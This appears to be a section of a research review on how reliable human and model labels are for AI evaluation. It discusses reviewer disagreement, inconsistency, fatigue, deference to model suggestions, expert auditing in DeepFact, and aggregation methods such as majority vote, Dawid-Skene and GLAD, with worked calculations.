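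The majority of the remaining 104 people disagreed with a safety expert's label on 34 percent of conversations. The expert chose "unsafe" and the majority "safe" in 30 percent of conversations, and the reverse happened in 4 percent. Random mistakes cannot explain this imbalance, since they would mostly cancel out across a hundred people. The public may have tolerated more risk, or may have overlooked subtle harms that the experts, who write the guidelines for such reviews, knew to look for. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet tell sincere differences of belief from error.

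Oesterling and colleagues, who did their work at Apple, tried to make progress on this by inferring each reviewer's working rule from the labels alone. They call the results annotator policy models and build them in four steps:

1. A language model lists words and phrases relevant to safety in a collection of texts. Software merges similar entries into a fixed vocabulary of concepts, such as "ammunition".
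2. Software marks which concepts appear in each text, without deciding whether they are harmful.
3. An algorithm finds a simple rule that predicts one reviewer's "unsafe" labels from those concepts. The rule may be a sum of weights or a list of combinations, any one of which makes a text unsafe.
4. The researchers compare the rules of different reviewers, or compare one reviewer's rule with a rule fitted to the experts' labels.

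Oesterling and colleagues first tested the method on five language models and on the published labels of two safety datasets. The inferred rules predicted between 71 and 91 percent of labels correctly on new texts. The paper's abstract puts the figure above 80 percent, but many individual results are lower. For one small model, the rule identified only 47 percent of the texts the model labelled unsafe. In a more encouraging test, they had the same model label texts under two sets of instructions, one to treat weapons as safe and the other to treat drugs as safe, and the inferred rules recovered the difference.

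These accuracy figures do not cover individual people, but Oesterling and colleagues went on to apply the method to the reviewers in DICES. They found three ways in which people's rules departed from the experts':

- Some people labelled a conversation unsafe because the user said something harmful, even though the chatbot responded safely. The instructions asked only about the chatbot, so the researchers class this as a mistake.
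- Some objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The researchers class this as ambiguity, because the policy does not say whether deflection is good enough.
- Some objected to follow-up questions that could prolong a harmful conversation, which the policy also leaves open.

Oesterling and colleagues also found differences between groups of reviewers. In one conversation, a user argued that the Earth is flat, and the chatbot responded kindly before asking whether the user had seen Mount Everest. Millennials tended to consider this unsafe, while older reviewers were more likely to accept it. The researchers present this as a difference in values but do not claim that age caused it.

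The method helps find patterns worth investigating, but it cannot show why a person follows a rule. Someone who flags a conversation with a harmful user may have misread the task, or may believe that a chatbot should end such conversations. The researchers concede this and suggest collecting explanations from reviewers. They also included the 19 people whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed, so some of the inferred rules may describe inattentive clicking.

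The three patterns are also limited because they all concern people who flagged replies that the experts had passed. When the majority and the experts disagreed in DICES, it was usually because the experts had flagged a reply that the majority passed. The patterns therefore leave the most common kind of disagreement with the experts largely unexplained.

Disagreements about chatbot quality have a similar mixture of causes. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined 100 disagreements from each of two datasets of human preferences. Some arose because the user's request had several reasonable interpretations, and others because reviewers missed errors or weighed them differently. Many reflected different tastes in formatting and style, or different views on whether the AI should have refused.

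*Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) recommends fixing disagreement that comes from mistakes or unclear guidelines, and recording disagreement that comes from personal beliefs. Whether the final label should preserve those beliefs is a separate question. To tell the two kinds of disagreement apart, a developer can ask people to judge the same items again, as Chew and colleagues did. People will usually correct a careless mistake the second time, but they may well repeat a misunderstanding, so the developer also needs to know their reasons to distinguish a misunderstanding from a difference in values.

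### The same reviewer on different days

People often judge the same AI answers differently the second time. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, then repeated the task three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 pairs, or 68 percent. When they had called one answer "much better", they repeated the choice 73.9 percent of the time, compared with 58.6 percent when they had called it "slightly better". Not all of the changes were reversals, because moving from a preference to a tie also counted as a change.

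This kind of inconsistency limits how often different people can agree. Two people with identical tastes would agree only about as often as one person agrees with themselves, which is about 68 percent of the time on these pairs. That estimate comes from ten people and 75 pairs, so the true figure could easily be ten points higher or lower.

How consistently reviewers repeat their own labels varies widely with the task. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two reviewers labelled a figure of speech in research papers. On 80 hidden repeats, one kept the original label 61 times and the other 67 times. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), reviewers compared pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale, and every repeated rating was within one point of the first. Agreement within one point is a lenient test, since a one-point shift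 can still move an item across a cut-off.

Larger studies in medicine have measured how often reviewers repeat their own judgments. In *Training on PD-L1 scoring in non-small cell lung cancer*, trained pathologists scored tissue samples for a protein that helps doctors choose a treatment. When they scored the samples again on a second day, they put 95.9 percent on the same side of a 1 percent cut-off as before, and 91.4 percent on the same side of a 50 percent cut-off. Pathologists are much less consistent when samples are harder to judge. According to figures quoted in *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies*, they repeated their own diagnosis for 92 percent of invasive breast cancers, 84 percent of early cancers confined to the milk ducts, and only 53 percent of samples with atypia, meaning abnormal but non-cancerous cells.

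Borgohain and Mariathas use the 53 percent figure to suggest that physicians' inconsistency with themselves could make up 20 to 40 percent of the HealthBench residual. This is little more than a guess, because atypia is the least consistent of the three categories and judging a chatbot's answer against a criterion is a different task from reading a biopsy. Showing a few hundred HealthBench cases to the same physicians twice would give a much better estimate.

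Label changes can also be systematic. Shvets (2026), in *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not*, compared one expert's readings of three Sumerian myths, made months apart. The expert divided the texts in nearly the same places but labeled the segments differently. The labels followed a similar sequence each time, but its stages started one step earlier or later. This looks more like a revised interpretation than carelessness.

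### Fatigue and distress

Some changes over time may come from tiredness. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled about 3,500 Setswana tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or unclear. Chance-corrected agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh. Agreement was no lower on tweets the students labelled quickly, and hardly lower on long ones.

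The researchers suspect that two of the students went on "autopilot", because they increasingly gave the same label several times in a row. Their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9. But putting the finished dataset's labels in random order would give an average run of about 1.6, so a modest change in how often the students used each label could account for much of the increase.

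Abdulmumin and colleagues found a stronger link with timing. Agreement was 0.98 when all three students labelled a tweet within a minute of each other, and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. A delay between two people's labels cannot itself change either label, so it must be a proxy for something else. The long delays came mostly in the later batches, when the students had deadlines and tests. Students who labelled the same tweet within a minute may also have been working side by side, where they could easily confer. Agreement did decline, but the study cannot establish that fatigue was the cause.

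Individual records from image labelling are clearer, because the correct answer is known. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes one person who labelled about 120 images almost perfectly before their accuracy fell sharply. The researchers chose this example for its dramatic drop, so it doesn't show how common such declines are. Measurements for particular tasks are scarce. *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) simulates tired reviewers using assumed losses in performance, because its literature review found no measured ones.

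Breaks and shorter sessions are the obvious remedies for reviewer fatigue. Showing responses in random order also helps, because gradual changes in how reviewers grade then affect all the models being compared about equally. If reviewers instead grade one model in the morning and another in the afternoon, a change in their grading can look like a difference between the models.

Distress could have a more consistent effect than tiredness. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) proposes that people who label under sustained psychological strain may prefer answers that offer immediate emotional comfort and unconditional validation. If strain affected 20 percent of labels and made reviewers 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting answer in those cases, they would choose it 3 percentage points more often overall. Collecting more labels under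 the same conditions would not remove this shift.

Shared working conditions would also make the labels from a large workforce less informative than they seem. In one of their illustrations, 1,000 reviewers work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the labels of people in the same group. The labels from all 1,000 are about as informative as those of 48 independent reviewers.

All of these numbers are assumptions, and the paper contains no data of its own. Its evidence of strain comes mainly from content moderation, where workers see violent and abusive material for long hours with little support. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say there is little direct evidence about people who compare chatbot answers, and none that strain has changed their labels.

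Four of their five predictions concern the behaviour of trained models. Those four are weak tests, because a company may have deliberately trained its model to comfort distressed users. The other prediction is that a reviewer's preference for validating answers grows with exposure to disturbing material. Testing it would require each reviewer's labels in order and a record of what they had seen beforehand, and only AI companies and their labelling contractors are likely to have both. They would also need to assign the material at random to separate the effect of exposure from a change in the kind of questions being judged.

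## When do reviewers agree and still get it wrong?

Reviewers who share a mistake can still agree. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, explain that reviewers may share a false assumption, or may misread a concept or follow an ambiguous instruction in the same way. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (2026) adds that high agreement may simply reflect shortcuts that all the reviewers take.

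A shared blind spot can raise agreement. Suppose two reviewers check 100 claims, of which 60 are sound, 20 contain an obvious error, and 20 contain an error visible only in the cited source. If both open the sources but each independently misses half of the hidden errors, each judges 90 claims correctly. They agree on about 90, and kappa is 0.76. If neither opens the sources, each judges only 80 claims correctly, but they agree on all 100 and kappa is 1.

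To detect a shared error, developers have to compare the labels with something outside the panel. One option is to mix in items whose correct labels are already known. These can only be a sample because, as Harvey and colleagues point out, nobody would need reviewers if every item had a known answer.

### Experts checking AI research reports

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) used items with known answers to test experts on the hard task of checking claims in "deep research reports", which AI agents write after searching and combining many sources. One report can contain hundreds of claims, and a difficult claim can take hours to check.

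In a pilot, a second reviewer from a slightly different specialty often deferred to the first, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

For the main study, the researchers recruited PhD students who had published as first authors in fields such as control theory and public health. Each expert wrote six research questions in their specialty, and three AI systems produced reports on them. The expert then chose the three reports they felt most confident checking. The test set has 15 reports, which implies only five experts. The researchers sampled about 40 claims per report, favouring those that were important or likely to be wrong.

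About a quarter of the claims were hidden items with known answers. The planned ratio was one supported claim to every four unsupported ones, and the test set ended up with 23 supported and 120 unsupported claims.

To make an unsupported claim, the researchers altered a real sentence from a report. In one case they switched which paper was credited with which finding. In another they changed the frequency of a resistance gene from about one in 1,000 bacterial cells to one in 300. They only had to confirm that each change introduced an error, which is much easier than checking a claim from scratch. For the supported claims, they chose narrow ones with an explicit citation. A language model and then a person checked that the source backed each claim.

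The experts knew that their full pay depended on passing hidden tests, but they labelled only 87 of the 143 known-answer items (60.8 percent) correctly.

### Audit-then-score

Huang and colleagues then tried a procedure they call audit-then-score, in which models can challenge the experts' labels:

1. A model checks each claim in the benchmark.
2. If it disputes the current label, it must submit its evidence and reasoning.
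3. An expert compares this with the rationale for the existing label, and accepts the change only if the model's case is stronger.
4. Accepted changes produce a new version of the benchmark, and only then do the researchers score the model.

The experts went through three rounds of audits after their initial labelling. In the last two, they audited DeepFact-Eval, the researchers' own checking agent.

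| Round | Model audited | Claims needing expert work | Share of expert time | Accuracy on known-answer items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 65.5% | 60.8% |
| 1 | General search agent with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 21.1% | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | 7.7% | 85.3% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 5.7% | 90.9% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that experts are much more reliable as auditors than as one-time labellers, and their breakdown of the first audit supports this. The claim counts below are calculated from their percentages.

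| Before the first audit | Known-answer items | Expert right after the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Expert and model both right | 64 | 64 |
| Only the model right | 40 | 32 |
| Only the expert right | 23 | 19 |
| Both wrong | 16 | 0 |

The model alone got 104 items right, or 73 percent. Experts who audited the model got 115 right, more than either the experts or the model had alone.

The last row shows the procedure's main weakness. An expert reconsiders a claim only when a model disputes its label, so an error that the expert and the model share stays in the benchmark until a different model catches it.

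### What the accuracy figures measure

The 60.8 percent figure depends heavily on the mix of items. If reviewers are scored only on telling supported claims from unsupported ones, a reviewer who rejected everything would score 84 percent, because 120 of the 143 items are unsupported. On the same assumption, the experts, who got 87 items right, caught between 64 and 87 of the 120 planted errors, or 53 to 73 percent.

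Experts' accuracy on ordinary claims could be much higher than 60.8 percent. Without the planted errors, about 27 percent of the test claims are unsupported. An expert who caught 53 percent of those and passed every supported claim would label about 87 percent of the claims correctly. The 60.8 percent figure is therefore good evidence that experts miss many errors, but it does not estimate how many of their ordinary labels are right.

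The mix of test items also makes the improvement to 90.9 percent harder to interpret. Experts who saw models repeatedly find errors may have become more suspicious, and rejecting more claims raises the score when most of the test items are wrong. Suspicion can't explain the whole gain, since rejecting every claim would score only 84 percent. Separate accuracy figures for supported and unsupported items would show how much suspicion contributed.

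Planted errors may also differ from natural ones, so accuracy on natural errors could be higher or lower. Huang and colleagues based their planted errors on mistakes they had seen in real reports, but each planted error has a definite answer, and many natural ones do not. For example, one report called reinforcement learning the "most promising approach" to scheduling under changing conditions. The expert marked this inconclusive because the field has no such consensus, but another expert might have accepted it. But the researchers also designed the planted errors to look plausible, which could make them harder to spot than careless mistakes.

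The researchers report that experts matched their own earlier labels on the ordinary claims 92.7 percent of the time about a month later. This again measures consistency. The experts could see all the models' verdicts and arguments when they relabelled, so a model that had misled them once could do so again.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from the models. The experts returned to the same claims in each round, and some would probably have caught mistakes on a second look without help. A comparison group that rechecked its labels without a model would have separated the two effects. The models also became stronger each round, so the rise from 80.4 to 90.9 percent reflects better challengers more than experts improving with practice.

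Scoring a model on labels revised after its own challenges creates a further risk. If a model's challenge leads an expert to accept a wrong label, the model's mistake is marked correct, and models that gave the right answer lose a point. Huang and colleagues recognise that repeated updates could make the benchmark favour the challengers' style of reasoning. They plan a new expert audit whenever accumulated changes exceed 5 percent of the labels.

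### Do reviewers defer to a model's suggestions?

In DeepFact's first audit, experts accepted the model's correction in 32 of the 40 cases where it was right (80 percent) and gave up a correct label in only 4 of the 23 cases where it was wrong (17 percent), so they were not simply deferring to it. The researchers had told them that both their own labels and the models' verdicts contained errors. But this audit involved the weakest of the three models, and 23 cases are too few for a precise estimate.

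Other studies have found more deference. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people judged whether sentences were factually correct, with different kinds of help from a model. When they saw the model's judgment with its evidence and reasoning, they did worse than unaided people on the sentences the model had got wrong. Showing them two contrasting judgments or only search results avoided this harm, but neither helped when the model was right, so people may have just ignored them. Audit-then-score also presents two opposing rationales, which may give the experts some protection.

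*Show me the evidence* (2026) reports a more reassuring result. Explanations that quoted relevant evidence and set out how it led to the AI's verdict did not make crowdworkers rely more on wrong advice than people who saw no explanation. Earlier studies had found that fluent summaries could mislead people. The paper warns that selectively chosen evidence could still be very persuasive, and that experts may respond differently from crowdworkers.

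A model's suggestions can also create agreement between reviewers. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025), 410 crowdworkers assigned themes to excerpts from community conversations. Five people labelled each excerpt. For the main set of 200 excerpts, some workers had no help and others saw labels suggested by GPT-4.

For 40 percent of the labels GPT-4 would have suggested, a majority of reviewers working without help chose the same label. When the form showed the suggestions, the share was between 81 and 87 percent, depending on how it displayed them. All five reviewers chose 8 percent of GPT-4's labels without help and 38 percent when the form had already highlighted them. Reviewers who saw suggestions were also more confident, but no faster.

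GPT-4's suggestions changed what the data appeared to show. The theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 occurrences to 19. GPT-4's F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false labels, rose from 0.47 to 0.79 because the researchers were now scoring it against labels it had influenced. The themes are subjective, so the experiment can't show that the new labels were worse, but it does show that agreement is no longer independent evidence once every reviewer has seen the same suggestion.

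Trained judges may show a similar effect on a more factual task. In *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025) studied an evaluation of AI search systems at the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). Human judges decided whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence in an AI answer. They labelled from scratch for 22 topics, and for 14 others they saw GPT-4o's label and could change it.

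| | From scratch | Editing GPT-4o's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Topics | 22 | 14 |
| Human labels | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Exact match with GPT-4o | 56% | 72.1% |
| Kappa (calculated from the published shares) | 0.33 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4o "partial", human "none" | 15.1% | 8.5% |
| GPT-4o "full", human "none" | 5.9% | 6.3% |

The mix of labels doesn't account for the difference, since kappa rises too. But the two conditions covered different topics, so some of the difference may come from easier material. The last two rows suggest that judges who saw GPT-4o's labels accepted more of its borderline "partial" verdicts, but disagreed with it as often as in the other condition when it labeled an unsupported sentence fully supported.

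A judge who accepts a suggestion may be right to do so. Thakur and colleagues sampled 537 disagreements between GPT-4o and the original judges, and asked another person to relabel them without seeing GPT-4o's label. On topics the original judges had labelled from scratch, this person matched GPT-4o 51 percent of the time and the original judge 31 percent. Some of the original judges had missed supporting text in the middle or at the end of a passage, and a suggestion could have prompted them to look again.

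On the edited topics, the same person still sided with GPT-4o more often than with the editor, by 52 percent to 37. If editors had overruled only GPT-4o's bad labels, their objections should mostly have been right. Seeing the labels therefore seems to have made people object less often without making their objections much more accurate. This conclusion is tentative because it relies on one person, who gave "full support" much more readily than the original judges and may have shared GPT-4o's leniency.

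### Automated raters that repeated an error

Language models can also share blind spots. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) built *HALLMARK*, a benchmark for tools that detect invented citations. When they checked its entries against live bibliographic databases, they found that some papers labelled as invented were real, and corrected the labels.

They then tested whether three independent raters, the language models Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, would have made the same mistake. The models judged 80 false citations from real incidents and 52 real papers whose labels the database check had corrected. The majority was right about 78 of the 80 false citations but repeated the original error on 35 of the 52 real papers.

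The raters did not agree closely overall (Fleiss' kappa was 0.24), so the errors did not occur under near-unanimous agreement. DeepSeek judged 87.1 percent of all the entries correctly, so it made at most 17 mistakes. It must therefore have been right but outvoted by the other two models on at least 18 of the real papers.

Two choices make the models look worse than they ordinarily are. Kim and colleagues counted "uncertain" as "invented", which penalises caution about real papers. They also selected the 52 papers because the original labels had been wrong, so these were probably harder than average. The test shows that adding more raters of this kind would not have replaced the database check, but it does not measure how often human reviewers make the same error.

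### What known-answer items can detect

Items with known answers can expose an error that every reviewer shares, as long as the organisers got the answers from another source. If similar experts write the answer key, it may contain the same mistakes as the labels it is supposed to test. Planting an error largely avoids this problem because the organisers know what they changed. In DeepFact, the experts later saw how the researchers had made each item and confirmed 99.3 percent of the answers.

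Hidden test items cover only the kinds of error that someone thought to include. Reviewers could catch every swapped citation and still overlook flawed experimental methods, and the test would not reveal this if none of its items had that flaw. The items also have to look like ordinary work, since reviewers who recognise a test may take more care over it.

Small sets of known-answer items give only a rough estimate of how often reviewers are wrong. A reviewer who gets all of 20 items right could still be mislabelling up to 14 percent of similar items, at 95 percent confidence. DeepFact's 143 items give a margin of about 8 points either way around 60.8 percent, and probably more, because the same few experts labelled all of them. The margin for the share of supported claims that experts wrongly reject could be as wide as 20 points, because there are only 23 such claims.

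Developers can infer from a low score that many labels are probably wrong, but not which ones. They still have to find the errors by looking up sources, as in HALLMARK, or by having someone challenge individual labels, as in DeepFact.

Known-answer items are also little use for questions without an agreed answer, such as which of two sound explanations is clearer. In *Beyond Agreement*, a paper on educational AI, Thomas, Borchers and Koedinger (2025) propose judging labels partly by their effects. For a tutoring system, that could mean checking whether students learn more when the system acts on the labels.

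## How can several reviewers' judgments be combined?

When several reviewers label the same item, developers need a rule for combining their labels into a single result. The simplest rule counts votes. More elaborate rules also estimate how reliable each reviewer is or how hard each item is. All these rules reduce random errors, and some can correct one reviewer's personal bias, but none can remove an error that all the reviewers share.

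### Majority vote

Majority vote gives an item the label that most of its reviewers chose. Suppose there are two possible labels, and three reviewers each have an independent 80 percent chance of being right. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896

With five reviewers, the majority is right if five, four or three of them are:

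0.8⁵ + 5 × 0.8⁴ × 0.2 + 10 × 0.8³ × 0.2² = 0.328 + 0.410 + 0.205 ≈ 0.942

By the same arithmetic, adding reviewers makes a majority vote less accurate when each reviewer is more likely to be wrong than right. Suppose a shared taste, such as a liking for confident writing, leaves each reviewer with only a 40 percent chance of being right on some items. The chance that the majority is right is then 0.4³ + 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 = 0.064 + 0.288 = 35.2 percent with three reviewers, and 0.010 + 0.077 + 0.230 = 31.7 percent with five.

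| Reviewers | Ordinary items | Items affected by the shared taste | All items, if one in five is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 40% | 72% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 35.2% | 78.7% |
| 5 | 94.2% | 31.7% | 81.7% |
| 13 | 99.3% | 22.9% | 84.0% |
| 101 | Nearly 100% | About 2% | About 80% |

In the last column, accuracy peaks at about 84 percent and then falls towards 80. Beyond about a dozen reviewers, extra votes barely improve accuracy on ordinary items but continue to make the wrong label more likely to win on the affected ones.

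Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026) analyse the same effect for biases about groups of people in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*. They find that when reviewers' biases point the same way, majority vote in a small crowd adds to the bias instead of removing it. For example, suppose five reviewers each flag 60 percent of comments by one group and 40 percent of equally harmless comments by another. If their flags are independent, the majority flags 68.3 percent and 31.7 percent, so the gap grows from 20 points to about 37.

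### Weighted voting

Majority vote can also be less accurate than the best reviewer alone. If one reviewer is right 90 percent of the time and two others are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right only 79.2 percent of the time, so the developer would do better to ignore the two weaker reviewers.

A better rule gives each vote a weight that depends on *p*, the reviewer's chance of being right:

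weight = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

This quantity, the log-odds, is 2.20 for the 90 percent reviewer and 0.41 for each of the others, so the best reviewer outvotes the other two combined. A reviewer who guesses at random gets a weight of 0. One who is right 30 percent of the time gets −0.85, so a "pass" from this person counts as evidence for "fail".

The weights also show how likely the result is to be correct. If the best reviewer passes an answer and the other two fail it, the total is 2.20 − 0.41 − 0.41 = 1.39 in favour of a pass, which means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80 percent chance that a pass is correct. No other rule makes fewer errors on average if the accuracies are known, the reviewers err independently, each is equally accurate on both labels, and both labels are equally common. If one label is more common, the log-odds of its frequency is added to the total in favour of that label.

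Estimating each reviewer's accuracy is the hard part. Developers can use items with known answers, but a reviewer who gets 18 of 20 right could plausibly have a true accuracy anywhere from 68 to 99 percent, which corresponds to a weight anywhere from about 0.8 to more than 4.

Another option is to weight reviewers by how often they match the consensus, though this can go wrong in less obvious ways. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (Beskorovainyi, 2026) describes such a rule from a working system for price statistics. Every reviewer starts with a weight of 1, which rises by 0.1 for each vote that matches the consensus, up to a limit of 2, and falls by 0.1 for each vote that doesn't. Anyone who agrees more often than not drifts up to the limit, so excellent and mediocre reviewers soon have equal weights. In simulations with three votes per item,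 the rule was exactly as accurate as majority vote.

### The Dawid-Skene algorithm

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that estimates the reviewers' error rates and the correct labels together, without any known answers. It builds an error table for each reviewer, showing how often that person gives each label for each possible true label, such as "flawed" or "sound". The table can distinguish a reviewer who flags too much from one who flags too little, even if both have the same overall accuracy. Other models adjust more directly for each reviewer's severity.

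Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, set out the procedure in full:

1. Take the majority vote as a provisional true label for each item.
2. Estimate the error tables. Count how often each reviewer gave each label to items of each provisional type, and how common each type is.
3. Estimate the labels again. For each possible true label, multiply its frequency by each reviewer's probability of responding as they did. Then scale the results so that they add up to 1.
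4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle. From the second round on, an item with a 36 percent chance of being flawed counts as 0.36 of a flawed item and 0.64 of a sound one.

For example, suppose reviewers A, B and C each check the same 20 AI answers for flaws. Majority vote calls ten of the answers flawed and ten sound, which gives these error tables:

| Reviewer | Flags when the majority says "flawed" | Flags when the majority says "sound" |
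|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| B | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| C | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

One answer got a pass from A and flags from B and C. If it is flawed, A missed the flaw and the other two caught it. If it is sound, A was right and the other two raised false alarms:

- Flawed: 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0405
- Sound: 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.0720

The chance of a flaw is therefore 0.0405 / (0.0405 + 0.0720) = 36 percent, and the algorithm overturns the majority. The same calculation for every combination completes the round:

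| A, B, C | Answers | Majority vote | Chance of a flaw after one round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag, flag, flag | 7 | Flawed | 97.9% |
| Flag, flag, pass | 1 | Flawed | 77.1% |
| Flag, pass, flag | 1 | Flawed | 77.1% |
| Pass, flag, flag | 1 | Flawed | 36.0% |
| Flag, pass, pass | 1 | Sound | 20.0% |
| Pass, flag, pass | 4 | Sound | 4.0% |
| Pass, pass, flag | 4 | Sound | 4.0% |
| Pass, pass, pass | 1 | Sound | 0.3% |

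In the second round, B and C appear to flag about 45 percent of sound answers instead of 40, and the chance that the disputed answer is flawed falls to 22 percent.

The new verdict is right only if B and C flag too much. They might be the only reviewers who open the cited sources, each catching some real errors that the other two miss. The algorithm would count those correct flags as false alarms, because it started from the majority vote, which went against them. It would then give B and C less weight on the one answer where they agreed against A.

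The choice of rule also changes the AI system's score, which is the share of its answers judged sound. Majority vote gives 50 percent, taking the more likely label for each answer after one round gives 55 percent, and adding up the probabilities gives about 54 percent.

Real applications need far more than 20 items. The algorithm estimates two numbers per reviewer when there are two possible labels, and 20 when there are five. If a reviewer has never flagged a sound answer, their estimated false-alarm rate is zero, so the algorithm would treat a single flag from them as proof of a flaw. Bonagiri and colleagues avoid this by adding small constants to the counts, but they warn that the estimates may still be unstable when labels are sparse.

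### What GLAD adds

Dawid-Skene assumes that a reviewer's error table is the same for every item with a given true label. Jacob Whitehill and colleagues dropped that assumption in GLAD, a 2009 model whose name stands for "generative model of labels, abilities and difficulties". *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) gives its formula for the chance that a reviewer labels an item correctly:

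chance of a correct label = 1 / (1 + e^(−*αβ*))

Here *α* is the reviewer's ability and *β* is how easy the item is. A reviewer with an ability of 2 is right 88 percent of the time on an item with an ease of 1, and 62 percent on one with an ease of 0.25. As the ease approaches zero, every reviewer's accuracy approaches 50 percent.

In this model, the log-odds weight of a vote is *αβ*. All the votes on one item share the same *β*, so difficulty lowers confidence in the result but doesn't change which of two equally common labels wins. Difficulty affects the winner only indirectly, through the ability estimates. A reviewer whose mistakes are all on hard items gets a higher ability estimate than one who makes the same number of mistakes on easy items.

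In its basic form, GLAD gives each reviewer one ability score, so it can't represent someone who flags too many items. It also can't represent an item that fools competent people, because it assumes that a reviewer with positive ability always has at least a 50 percent chance of labeling an item correctly.

Models from educational testing instead handle the second gap by subtracting an item's difficulty from a reviewer's ability, so a reviewer with an ability of 2 has only a 27 percent chance of correctly labeling an item with a difficulty of 3. *Learning from Crowds with Unsupervised Item Response Models* (Wullschleger, Zarharan and colleagues, 2026) tested such models on six sets of human labels with expert-confirmed answers. Some versions also had error tables like Dawid-Skene's. The educational-testing models were the most consistent across datasets and had the best results on four of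 the six, but their margins over the next-best method were small. Error tables helped most on photographs of animal species that people easily confuse.

### Simulated and real reviewers

Beskorovainyi's simulations show when Dawid-Skene helps most. Each of 60 runs had 1,500 items and 12 reviewers: five experts, five mediocre reviewers and two who were usually wrong. In one variation, mediocre reviewers replaced the two bad ones. In another, every reviewer was 10 percentage points less accurate on positive items and 10 points more accurate on negative ones. The table gives the share of correct labels with five votes per item.

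| Simulated reviewers | Majority vote | Dawid-Skene |
|---|---|---|
| No usually-wrong reviewers | 91.1% | 94.6% |
| Two usually-wrong reviewers | 87.3% | 94.4% |
| The same, with more errors on positive items | 84.1% | 95.0% |

Dawid-Skene gained most in the last row, where errors depended on the true label. It led there by 8.7 to 10.8 points, depending on whether items had three, five or seven votes. This makes sense because the error tables record the reviewers' shared tendency to miss positives, which vote counting cannot correct for.

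The better labels also improved a model that Beskorovainyi trained on them. In the standard setting with five votes, the most accurate type of classifier reached an F1 score of 0.988 when trained on Dawid-Skene labels, 0.970 on majority labels and 0.997 on the true labels.

These conditions favour Dawid-Skene because the simulated reviewers erred independently and had fixed error rates, as the algorithm assumes. Real reviewers find the same items hard and may misread the same instruction.

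Bonagiri and colleagues tested the methods on people's judgments of AI outputs. In one dataset, 65 people compared answers from six chatbots, and only 16.6 percent of answers had unanimous labels. The researchers repeatedly removed some reviewers and checked whether the ranking of the chatbots changed. It changed least when they added up the Dawid-Skene probabilities, somewhat more when they kept only the likeliest labels, and most with majority vote. On two datasets with less disagreement, one about abusive language and the other about the accuracy of summaries, all three methods gave perfectly stable rankings. On a small set of medical summaries, adding up the probabilities was slightly less stable than the other two methods.

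A stable ranking can still be wrong. If every reviewer favours long answers, removing a few reviewers won't change the ranking, and the wordiest chatbot will stay near the top. For the chatbot data, the researchers also had to convert preferences between two answers into "incorrect", "partial" and "correct". An answer may be correct and still lose to an excellent one, so part of what their model treats as reviewer error may come from which answers were paired.

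### How much confidence an aggregated label deserves

Aggregation rules can also estimate how likely a label is to be right. These estimates are calibrated if they match how often the labels are right, so that, for example, labels given 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (Singer, Arab and colleagues, October 2026) reported the first study of whether such estimates are calibrated, covering 39 sets of human labels. Majority vote was underconfident, while Dawid-Skene and GLAD were overconfident.

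Majority vote is underconfident when the share of votes is used as the probability that the chosen label is right. If five independent reviewers are each right 80 percent of the time and split 4 to 1, the vote share is 80 percent. But each vote multiplies the odds by 4, and the dissenting vote cancels one of the other four, which leaves odds of 4³ = 64 to 1, or a probability of 98.5 percent. Adding reviewers doesn't fix this, because about 80 percent of a very large panel would still vote for the right label on every item, even though the majority would almost never be wrong.

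Dawid-Skene multiplies the odds, which gives good probabilities only if the reviewers err independently. Suppose 104 people rate a conversation, as in one part of the DICES safety dataset, and Dawid-Skene estimates that each is 70 percent accurate. A split of 62 to 42 would then give odds of about 23 million to 1, even though two in five people disagreed with the majority. Singer and colleagues prove that the ideal weighted vote is perfectly calibrated when its assumptions hold. The overconfidence on real data therefore means that the assumptions are wrong, the estimated error rates are wrong, or both.

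The table shows the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy on the human datasets, in percentage points.

| Method | Original gap | After temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 12.0 | 10.6 |
| Dawid-Skene | 13.6 | 5.9 |
| GLAD | 13.7 | 6.1 |

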